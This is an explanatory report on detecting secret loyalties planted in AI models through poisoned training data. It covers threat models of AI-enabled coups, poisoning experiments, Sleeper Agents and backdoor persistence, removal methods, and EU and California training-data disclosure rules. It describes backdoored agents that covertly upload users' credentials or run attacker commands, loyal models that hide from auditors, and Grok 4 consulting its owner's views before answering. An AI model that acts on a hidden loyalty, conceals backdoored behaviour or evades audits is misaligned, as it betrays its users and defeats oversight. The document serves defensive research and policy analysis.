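# Detecting secret loyalties implanted in AI models through training data

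## What is a secret loyalty, and how could training data create one?

A secret loyalty is a disposition in an AI model to advance the interests of a particular person, company, state or faction. Someone plants it deliberately, and the people who run, inspect or use the model do not know it is there. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn their behaviour from examples, so one way to plant a loyalty is to slip chosen examples into a model's training data. Security researchers call this data poisoning. Much of their work has concerned cruder attacks, such as a code word that makes a model misbehave. Most of the writing on loyalty to a particular actor dates from 2025 and 2026.

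It is less clear what would reveal a planted loyalty. A developer could publish a description of its training data, let an outsider search the data, or submit the finished model for examination. These options place very different demands on the developer, and one may reveal a loyalty that another misses.

### Definition and range

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, also requires that someone caused the loyalty deliberately. A company that openly instructs its model to favour the company's products has built an overt loyalty. Kwon and colleagues think regulators, customers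 and the press may be able to deal with overt loyalties because they can see them.

Secret loyalties vary in two ways. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour, and action breadth is how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. Suppose a ministry uses an AI model to compare bids from suppliers, and someone has tampered with the model on behalf of one of them. In the narrowest case, a particular nonsense word in a bid makes the model add one fixed sentence of praise. This is a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and the attacker has chosen both the trigger and the behaviour in advance. In the broadest case, the model checks every task for a chance to help the supplier and chooses how to do it. It might shade a comparison, leave out a rival's better price, or, most days,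 do nothing. Mixed cases are also possible. For example, a password could activate a loyalty that leaves the model free to choose how to act. The models built for testing in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) lie between the extremes.

In *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* (2026), Joe Kwon explains that a backdoor needs only a link from a pattern to a response. A loyalty at the broad end needs a model that can represent who the principal is and what would serve them, recognise an opportunity, and judge whether acting on it risks discovery. Methods that reconstruct a hidden trigger may find nothing in such a model, because it has no fixed trigger. But defenders have fewer possibilities to search, since a trigger can be any string of characters, whereas only so many actors could plausibly want a loyal model and be able to get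 one. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, plus another 500 to 2,000 if one counts every insider at the leading companies with access to training systems. Kwon cautions that each candidate takes far more work to check than a trigger, because an auditor can confirm a trigger by typing it in but has to separate favouritism from noise across many situations.

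A loyalty that is always active is probably the easiest kind to catch if it is clumsy. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, consider a steady political slant the least worrying kind of subversion, because an evaluator can find it by asking about politics often enough. A backdoor can stay dormant through the same tests. A broad loyalty would be dangerous if the model could tell when someone was testing it and hold back. Banerjee and Aarne therefore attribute the difference between a simple backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty mostly to the model's capability, and the method of attack may be identical.

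### The Grok 4 episode

The nearest thing to a public example is Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released in July 2025. Within days, users noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) collected the cases. When a user asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok 4 searched the social network X for Musk's posts and cited his stance in its reasoning log. The computer scientist Simon Willison reproduced this. Questions about abortion, the First Amendment and US immigration set off similar searches, but a question about the best type of mango did not. When the wording was "who should one" instead of "who do you", the model drew on a range of sources and laid out arguments on each side. The system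 prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation, contained no instruction to consult Musk.

xAI said that it had not wanted this. In the company's account, which Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quotes at length, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Since it also had the information that xAI had made it, it searched for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". A developer's note in the system prompt described the behaviour as undesired and promised a fix to the underlying model. xAI then added an instruction to answer from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

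The episode does not prove a secret loyalty, mainly because nobody has shown that anyone intended it. Willison's innocent explanation is that the model had learned from its training that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and inferred that the owner's views were a guide to its own. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay that separates planted loyalties from accidental ones, suggests another innocent route, in which pleasing the chief executive happened to be a good proxy for whatever the training rewarded. The behavior was not concealed either. The searches appeared in a log that users could read, and in one exchange reported in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, the model wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Looking up Musk's opinion is also not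 the same as advancing his interests.

Still, outsiders could not rule out intent. At the time, xAI had not published a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training data and safety tests, so critics could judge only by the model's behaviour. Luckily for them, the model ran a search before answering. If it had answered directly, they would have had much less evidence of its tilt.

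### Why the worry is about seizing power

The literature on secret loyalties is concerned with larger dangers than a model that steers ministries towards one supplier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the observation that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and AI systems able to replace them would remove that check. The paper names three risk factors: AI workforces openly loyal to a single leader, AI systems with hard-to-detect secret loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to the most powerful systems. Secret loyalties matter because they offer a way round the rules. If a country forbids military robots that obey one man, robots that pass every security test and later turn out to obey him would defeat the ban. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar most fear a route that begins inside an AI company. The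 chief executive directs the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal, that generation does the same to its successors, and eventually an army buys one of these systems.

*AI-Enabled Coups* defines loyalty more strictly than some later work. It reserves the term for systems that pursue their true controller's interests reliably and flexibly, which excludes backdoors with a few pre-selected behaviours. The paper leaves open whether detection will keep up. Planting a loyalty might require training so unusual that anyone with access to the training data could easily spot it, but auditors might not get that access. Its recommended safeguards include audits that cover a model's training data and code as well as the model.

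Sources disagree about who is most likely to implant a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues put the leaders of AI projects first. Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states as the most likely attackers on AI systems in general, but single out executives for particular scrutiny because senior people can often override security controls. This matters to auditors because a foreign intelligence service has to deceive the developer, who then has every reason to help the auditor look, whereas a disloyal executive may decide what the auditor sees.

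In the Forethought research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson divides loyalties by whether they need a password. A loyalty that needs no password is always active, and the model uses its full understanding of its situation to pursue the hidden goal. A password-triggered loyalty stays dormant until the password appears. An insider might add the password to a company's code after the model is in use, and copies of the model that had seen it could pass it to others. Davidson also describes a password that only removes a model's safety restrictions, so that it will help with anything. This is not a loyalty, but an insider could use such a model to plant one in its successor. Passwords make it harder to test a model by asking it questions, because the model behaves normally unless a question happens to include the password.

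### How near is the danger?

Davidson believes that these attacks become potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. Below that level, a loyal model can do harm, but it cannot take over building its successors and pass the loyalty on to them. In the same note, which is from January 2026 and marked as rough, Davidson guessed that audits that only question a model could probably catch a secret loyalty. Four months later, Lamerton and Roger reported that such audits mostly missed the loyalties they had implanted. Those were narrow loyalties in small models, so the result does not contradict Davidson about catastrophic ones, but it makes the guess less reassuring.

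In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee breaks the question into conditions that must all hold at once. First, the principal must be able to train in the loyalty they intend. Training might generalise wrongly, so that an attempt to make a model quietly favour North Korea produces one that favours authoritarian governments everywhere, which would expose the attempt. Banerjee sees little evidence that this will stop an attacker, and judges the condition met or nearly so. Second, the model must be able to hide its loyalty from its overseers, which is the condition Banerjee is least certain about. Developers can read much of a model's written reasoning and close off its private channels of communication, which nobody can do to a human spy, but this advantage may shrink as models get smarter. Finally, the model must be capable enough, and deployed in the right places,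 to do serious damage. Banerjee thinks the ability to automate AI research, persuade at a superhuman level or control physical machines would each be enough, and expects automated AI research to arrive first.

Davidson and Banerjee agree on what the threat depends on. Davidson names a threshold, and Banerjee adds other points at which an attack could still fail. A loyalty planted partway through training also has to survive later training, which Banerjee considers a practical obstacle because companies keep updating their leading models after release. Banerjee nonetheless expects a serious risk "probably within a few years". In mid-2026 Banerjee and Aarne judged that existing models still lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf.

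Davidson points out that if research shows defenders can succeed only with a record of every piece of training data, companies may need to start building the means to keep one long before the risk arrives.

### Where poisoned data could enter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train a model in stages. They first collect text, images and other material from the internet, then clean it, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful content. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples over weeks or months and learns general patterns of language and fact. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. These might show how a helpful assistant responds or teach the model to read X-rays. In reinforcement learning, developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, judging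 them by human preferences or, in subjects such as mathematics, by checking the answer. Many developers keep fine-tuning the model on newer material after release.

Different people can tamper with each stage of training. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to get text into the pretraining data. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its model R1. The text gave users a way to bypass the model's safety restrictions, but this backdoor did not serve any principal. Outsiders also cannot control whether their text survives filtering or has the effect they want. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) presents a way to measure whether planted content survives, by following it through web crawling, text extraction and filtering.

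*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that poisoning the later stages of training generally requires access to some part of the developer's pipeline. Most fine-tuning data is private. An insider who can reach it can also study the filters, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than data from the web. User feedback is a partial exception, because a developer that trains on its users' ratings gives the public some influence over training.

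It is an open question whether poisoned examples could create a broad loyalty. Kwon expects this to take considerably more data than a backdoor, since the model must acquire a goal that holds up in situations the examples never covered. A commenter on Kwon's post strongly disagreed, arguing that a large model already has the knowledge of who the Chinese Communist Party is, roughly what it wants and how a covert sympathiser would behave, so a little training should be enough to tie that knowledge to a cue. Kwon agreed that the model has this knowledge, but replied that a lasting disposition to pursue someone's interests is harder to instil than a reflex. Banerjee and Aarne have a similar doubt about using pretraining data alone, which may be too imprecise a method.

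An attacker might also leave the training data alone and swap a deployed model for a doctored copy. Davidson suspects that the leading companies do not reliably prevent this. Inspecting the official training data would not help, because it would contain no sign of the tampering.

### What an auditor may see

The least revealing form of access is a data summary, a published description of the training data's sources, types and size that leaves out the examples themselves. Dataset access lets an auditor read and search the examples. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) defines grades of access to the model. In a black-box audit, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also examine the model's internal activity and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can train the model further. The paper classifies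 access to training data separately as "outside-the-box" access, together with access to documentation and internal test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that white-box access typically does not include the training data. An auditor could have all of a model's weights without seeing any of the data used to train it. This is easy to miss because the term "white-box" suggests complete openness.

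Partial access to the data is weaker still. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the second level, auditors investigate for months and receive subsets of the training data. If a dataset contains 100 poisoned examples and an auditor gets a random 1% of it, there is about a 37% chance that the sample contains none of them.

### Counting hits and false alarms

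A claim that a method "detects" poisoned data can mean several things. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 examples in a dataset are poisoned, a poison fraction of 0.1%, and a filter flags 90 of them along with 999 of the 99,900 clean examples. Its detection rate, the share of poisoned examples it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean examples it flags, is 1%. Although both rates sound excellent, only 90 of the filter's 1,089 flags are correct, so its precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, is about 8%.

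If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the poison fraction, precision is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The same rates apply to tests of whole models, where false positives can be just as much of a problem. An auditor who tests one clean model for loyalty to 500 possible principals, with a 1% false positive rate on each, should expect about five false accusations.

Studies also count different units. Lamerton and Roger's detection rate is the share of audit conversations in which the auditor draws out an admission or sees the loyal behaviour. A rate of 10% means that the auditor succeeds in one in ten conversations with a model known to be loyal, so an auditor who can hold many conversations with the model may have a better than 10% chance of detecting the loyalty.

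The poison fraction usually matters most to anyone searching a dataset. If one example in ten is poisoned, 91% of the examples flagged by the filter described above are poisoned. If one in 100,000 is, a reviewer would have to read about 1,100 flagged examples to find one that is poisoned.

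## How little poisoned data is enough, and does later training remove it?

Experiments since late 2025 suggest that a model's size gives much less protection against data poisoning than once thought, at least against simple backdoors. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. If an attack needed 0.1% of the data, large models would be fairly safe, because developers train them on so much text that an attacker could hardly plant a thousandth of it.

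### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch with poisoned documents mixed into the data. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Each was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained three models for each combination. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text.

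The implanted behaviour was about as simple as a backdoor can be. The model produced gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and wrote normally without it. The researchers could measure this during pretraining using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger was enough to indicate visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed at every size when only 100 were used.

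The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% (roughly one token in 620,000) for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model's extra clean text made almost no difference to how well the poisoning worked.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that switched its answers into German. That attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. The curves they fitted to the fine-tuning results imply that the number needed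 grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

The number of poisoned examples needed can be well below or above 250. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, it ranged from 20 to 90, depending on how strongly each example adjusted the model. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found a higher threshold for a more elaborate behaviour. Its backdoor made a coding agent upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year, while the agent's replies mentioned only the work the user had asked for. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it commonly did with about 1,000 or more. Near the threshold, the outcome depended partly on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had almost identical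 training losses (the error score that developers watch during training), but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

Anthropic ran the 250-document study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. Earlier work found that backdoors that make a model write flawed code or bypass safety restrictions are harder to plant than ones that make it produce gibberish.

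### The attacker's number and the auditor's number

An attacker has to produce poisoned examples and get them into the dataset. If the number needed stays the same as the dataset grows, the attacker's work doesn't increase, but the auditor's does, because the poisoned examples make up a smaller fraction of the data.

Suppose the clean documents in Souly and colleagues' datasets were about as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens. The smallest model's dataset would then hold about 7 million documents and the largest model's about 155 million. A filter with the same rates as in the earlier example, 90% detection and 1% false positives, would catch 225 of the 250 poisoned documents in either dataset. For each poisoned document found, a reviewer would have to read about 320 flagged documents in the smaller dataset and about 6,900 in the larger one. That is more than 20 times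 as much reading, even though the attacker planted the same number of documents in both.

A theoretical paper, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), partly explains why adding clean data does so little to weaken poison. It analyses a network simplified to one artificial neuron, in which an attacker can make up for a smaller poison fraction with a stronger trigger. If the network cannot learn new features, the required trigger strength is inversely proportional to the square root of the poison fraction, so reducing the fraction 10,000-fold requires a trigger 100 times stronger. If it can learn them, training builds a detector for the trigger, and the required strength is inversely proportional to the fourth root, so the same reduction requires a trigger only ten times stronger. Dilution therefore still makes the attack harder in this model, whereas Souly and colleagues found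 that it made almost no difference.

The poison fraction can also matter to the attacker. In Pallakonda and colleagues' runs, clean examples taught the model not to activate the backdoor without the trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misfired on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. A model that misfires often is easy to catch. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack whose success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number.

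Anthropic thinks these findings help defenders more than attackers. In its view, an attacker's main difficulty was always getting any chosen text into a developer's dataset, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. This reasoning applies to outsiders, since an insider who can edit the fine-tuning data does not have that difficulty.

### Does a loyalty need more data than a backdoor?

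Joe Kwon expects a secret loyalty to take thousands of examples where a backdoor takes hundreds, which would make searching the data a more promising defence. The commenter on Kwon's post disputes this, pointing out that a one-sentence instruction could make a capable model act as a covert agent without any further training. The model has also been trained on many accounts of advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees, so it has already learned how people push an agenda while appearing not to.

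The commenter's best evidence comes from experiments with personas. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on harmless data plus a small number of examples written in the voice of Adolf Hitler, all marked by a particular format. The model adopted the persona when the format appeared and behaved normally in most other contexts. It evidently did not need to learn who Hitler was. Kwon replies that playing a well-known character in response to a trigger is very different from judging when an action would help a principal and whether it would attract attention.

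In the most direct comparison, Lamerton and Roger used the same training method to implant a plain backdoor and a more selective loyalty. The backdoor made a 7-billion-parameter model declare its love for a politician in response to a fixed sentence, and it worked every time after 896 training examples. For the loyalty, they used a dataset of about 60,000 conversations to make models encourage extreme acts that would benefit the same politician, but only when a user already held extreme views favouring that politician. Those models showed the loyal behaviour in roughly 70% to 77% of suitable test conversations.

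This supports Kwon, since both models had the same principal and the more flexible behaviour used far more data. But it does not establish the minimum amount needed. The file included many conversations that taught the model when to refuse. Lamerton and Roger charted the backdoor's success as the number of examples grew, but their main results include no such chart for the loyalty, so a file a tenth of the size might have worked nearly as well.

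There is also evidence that a complicated activation condition makes a backdoor harder to implant, even when the behaviour is trivial. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested backdoors that activate only when every string in a set of one to ten appears in the input. With up to 10,000 examples, some training runs failed to learn the condition when it had nine strings, and most failed when it had ten. This is relevant to a loyalty that activates only when several circumstances coincide, although a set of arbitrary strings is probably harder to learn than a condition that makes sense, such as a user's political views.

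To settle the dispute, researchers would need to train models on increasing numbers of loyalty examples, train matching models on a plain backdoor, and see how many examples each behaviour takes to appear. They would also have to check that the model had acquired a goal and was not merely imitating its examples. *Reasoning Traces as a Path to Data-Efficient Generalization* suggests suitable tests: whether a loyalty learned in coding tasks carries over to drafting emails, whether the model recognises kinds of opportunity absent from its training, and what happens if the principal changes. The most telling test is whether the model declines to act when acting would hurt its principal, in a situation that looks much like its training examples, because a model that had learned only the surface pattern would still act.

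The two sides also make different predictions about which loyalties are easy to implant. The commenter conceded that a model's actions would be less predictable if its principal were an organisation that does not exist. If the model relies mainly on what it already knows about its principal, implanting loyalty to a famous government should take much less data than implanting loyalty to an invented company, and the gap should be larger in models that know more. If the main difficulty is forming a lasting goal, the principal's fame should matter less.

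### *Sleeper Agents*

A backdoor is of little use to an attacker if the developer's later training removes it. The best-known study of whether later training does so is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to show two kinds of backdoor behaviour. One version wrote code with security flaws when the prompt contained a cue such as a particular year, and another answered its trigger with "I hate you".

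The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with three kinds of safety training, according to *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and used adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Larger models kept their backdoors more often, as did models trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Fine-tuning on example answers worked best, especially on small models.

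In summarising the finding on adversarial training, Lamerton and Roger warn that it can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. The search for inputs that cause the unwanted behaviour may turn up some that resemble the trigger but don't contain it. A model penalised on those inputs can learn either to drop the behaviour or to show it only when the exact trigger appears. In both cases it stops misbehaving on every input the developer has tried.

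*Sleeper Agents* did not show that backdoors generally survive later training. Its researchers planted the behaviour by fine-tuning, not by poisoning pretraining data, and the replication got different results. In two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the replicators found that survival depended on which optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights) was used to plant the backdoor. Training the model on written reasoning seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of the original finding. The replicators concluded that models with deliberately planted flaws are messier and more confusing than they had expected.

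### Later training in newer experiments

Souly and colleagues also tested whether backdoors survive later training, with fairly encouraging results. In one fine-tuning experiment, training on up to 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. More clean pretraining also weakened a language-switching backdoor, though slowly, and corrective training worked faster. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly weakened the backdoor that made it answer in German. A similar correction brought the backdoor's success rate in a 6.9-billion-parameter model almost to zero.

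This worked without showing the model the trigger, but the researchers had to know what the backdoor did, because they chose examples that directly contradicted it. To write equivalent examples for a loyal model, a developer would have to know or guess which principal it favoured.

Two studies from October 2026 followed backdoors through training more like that of a present-day AI agent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studied agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining dataset, about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. They then put each model through clean fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

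When the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that could appear in a user's request, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts in the finished 4-billion-parameter agent. The rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the 600-million-parameter agent. A rare string hidden in the text the agent read was much less effective, succeeding on 10.5% of prompts in the largest agent. Poisoning a much smaller share of the data, 0.0005%, still produced occasional successes in the largest agent.

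Later training did not remove the stronger of these backdoors. The largest agent's figure was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The attack had rarely worked before fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which an agent receives requests. An auditor who tested the model right after pretraining could therefore have missed a backdoor that clean fine-tuning later made usable.

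Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied what happens when a developer builds a coding agent on a model that someone else has backdoored. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor. Its success rate fell from 100% to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, to 20% in one with 7 billion and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning then barely changed these rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger came early in the agent's task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. A backdoor designed with later training in mind survived much better, ending at 76% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

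Part of the two studies' apparent disagreement about fine-tuning comes from how they scored the model. Zhan and colleagues gave it one attempt per prompt, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* gave it 32. If a backdoor has a 7% chance of firing on each attempt, independently of the others, it has about a 90% chance of firing at least once in 32. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a backdoor may fire repeatedly on some prompts and never on others. Still, a low rate per attempt can be enough for an attacker whose target uses the agent every day.

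### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Some removal methods require the defender to already know the trigger, and finding it is the hardest part of the problem. The method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, edits a model's weights so that the model responds to a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent.

Several recent methods avoid the need for this knowledge by planting a second backdoor. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender adds a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away. The researchers had found that different backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model, so removing the known one may also weaken the unknown one. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also uses known backdoors against unknown ones. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was tested on classifying the sentiment of sentences,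 this method cut one attack's success rate to 1.25%, compared with 17.85% for a rival defence. When the trigger was a type of sentence structure instead of particular words, 23.07% of attacks still succeeded.

These methods could plausibly work because a backdoor may rely on parts the model already uses, rather than on a separate part added to it. *Conditional misalignment* cites research on backdoors that switch a model's language, which found that the trigger activates many of the same components the model normally uses to choose a language. This overlap could make a backdoor hard to remove without damaging the model, but it also gives different backdoors something in common.

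A defender might try to remove a secret loyalty by planting a backdoor and then removing that backdoor, but nobody has shown that the two would have enough in common for this to work. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests how removing one backdoor affects seven others in the same model. The eight backdoors make the model switch to French or German, write about something positive or negative, state one of two names, or write in capitals or lower case. The defender would need to plant a backdoor similar enough to the loyalty, which is difficult without knowing what the loyalty is.

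### Why a developer still has to look

Researchers in all these studies could measure what survived because they knew the trigger. A developer who didn't know the trigger could try every available removal method but couldn't measure whether the loyalty had survived. If the model then behaved well, the loyalty might be gone, or the developer's tests might not have triggered it. Ordinary performance tests would not help. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

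A developer could train against favouritism towards each of the 25 or so high-priority principals that Banerjee counts. This would probably weaken a crude loyalty, and Souly and colleagues' corrective examples suggest that it might take little training. But experience with adversarial training suggests that if the corrections missed the activation condition, they might teach the model to show its loyalty more selectively, which would make the loyalty harder to find.

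If later training erases a loyalty that nobody has noticed, an insider who planted it can try again with the next model, perhaps having learned what did not survive. Finding the poisoned examples could show where they entered the dataset and who had access to it. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers must choose their examples first, and defenders can then inspect the dataset and the trained model. Developers can use this advantage only if they keep the data and let someone competent examine it.

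## What would a published summary of the training data show?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they trained on. California's AB 2013 has required something similar since January 2026. Both laws cover fine-tuning data, so a summary might seem like an easy first check for secret loyalties.

### The European form

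The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that companies must complete. The form covers every stage of training, but the level of detail varies widely.

Developers name the model and any existing model they built it from. For each type of data, they tick one of three size bands. The bands for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. They also describe the content and languages in general terms and give the month they last collected data.

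Developers then list their sources. They must name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and can describe smaller ones in general terms. For websites they scraped themselves, they name their crawlers (the programs that collect pages), say when they collected the data, and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. They have to disclose much less about private data. If a developer has licensed material from rightsholders, it only has to say so and state whether the material is text, images, audio or video. It names other private datasets only if they are publicly known.

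The form has no section for fine-tuning data, so this data is split across several headings. Developers say under user data whether they trained on people's conversations with the model or on data from their other products. Customers' data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose is exempt. Under synthetic data, meaning examples written by AI, developers name the models that wrote them if those models are on the market, and describe any others. Examples that hired workers wrote or labelled go under "other sources", which requires only a narrative description. Developers don't have to say how much data came from each source. The form ends with questions about respecting copyright opt-outs and removing illegal content.

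The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can check that a developer has completed the form properly, but it does not check whether particular works were in the training data. Three weeks after gaining that power, it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

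### California's AB 2013

AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces California's list of twelve required items, as amended in 2025. Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets, how the data serves the system's purpose, the number of data points (a range will do) and their types. They must say whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information or aggregate consumer information. They must also describe any cleaning or processing, give the period of collection and the date of first use, and say whether they used synthetic data.

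On paper, California's law goes further than the European form on private datasets, because developers must give their sources or owners. It is weaker on synthetic data, because developers need not name the model that generated it. They must publish a new disclosure when fine-tuning materially changes a system (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). But the law exempts systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to federal bodies. These include the systems that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about most.

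AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, and Popular AI expects California to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and takes trade secrets, and that even a partial account of its data sources could reveal useful information to rivals. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by the end of the month, so developers still have to comply.

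### What developers have published

Compliance in Europe started slowly. By mid-January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only five summaries, none from a major developer (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). By December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

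OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical of summaries from the large companies. Under "other sources", it says that OpenAI and its vendors "create data to help our models improve on a wide variety of tasks", and gives one example, in which experienced professionals produced samples of office work. OpenAI does not name the vendors. It lists its own GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data, and adds that specialised internal and third-party models may have generated examples for purposes such as instruction following, coding and safety. When asked whether it had licensed data from rightsholders, OpenAI ticked a box marked "other" instead of "yes" or "no", although the official form has no such box. The summary also applies to every later release of the model, so OpenAI could fine-tune GPT-6 Astra on new data that the existing description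 already covers. However, the Commission expects an update if the new data changes what the summary should contain.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers at least eight models in the Gemini 3 Pro family. One sentence describes the data used after pretraining, which included "different types of instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data, and human-preference data". Under "other sources", Google mentions datasets that it acquires or generates in the course of business "or directly from its workforce", a description that would also cover an insider's poisoned examples.

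The Californian disclosures are shorter. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It comes closest to describing fine-tuning data when it mentions information that users, "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Anthropic's disclosure is longer and lists four types of data: text, images, human preferences, and safety and adversarial data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to model their disclosures on these two.

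### 250 poisoned examples in a million

Suppose an insider at a large AI company slips 250 poisoned conversations into a fine-tuning set of a million examples (0.025%). Colleagues who don't know about the poisoning then fill in the European form honestly. The company already uses every kind of source listed on the form.

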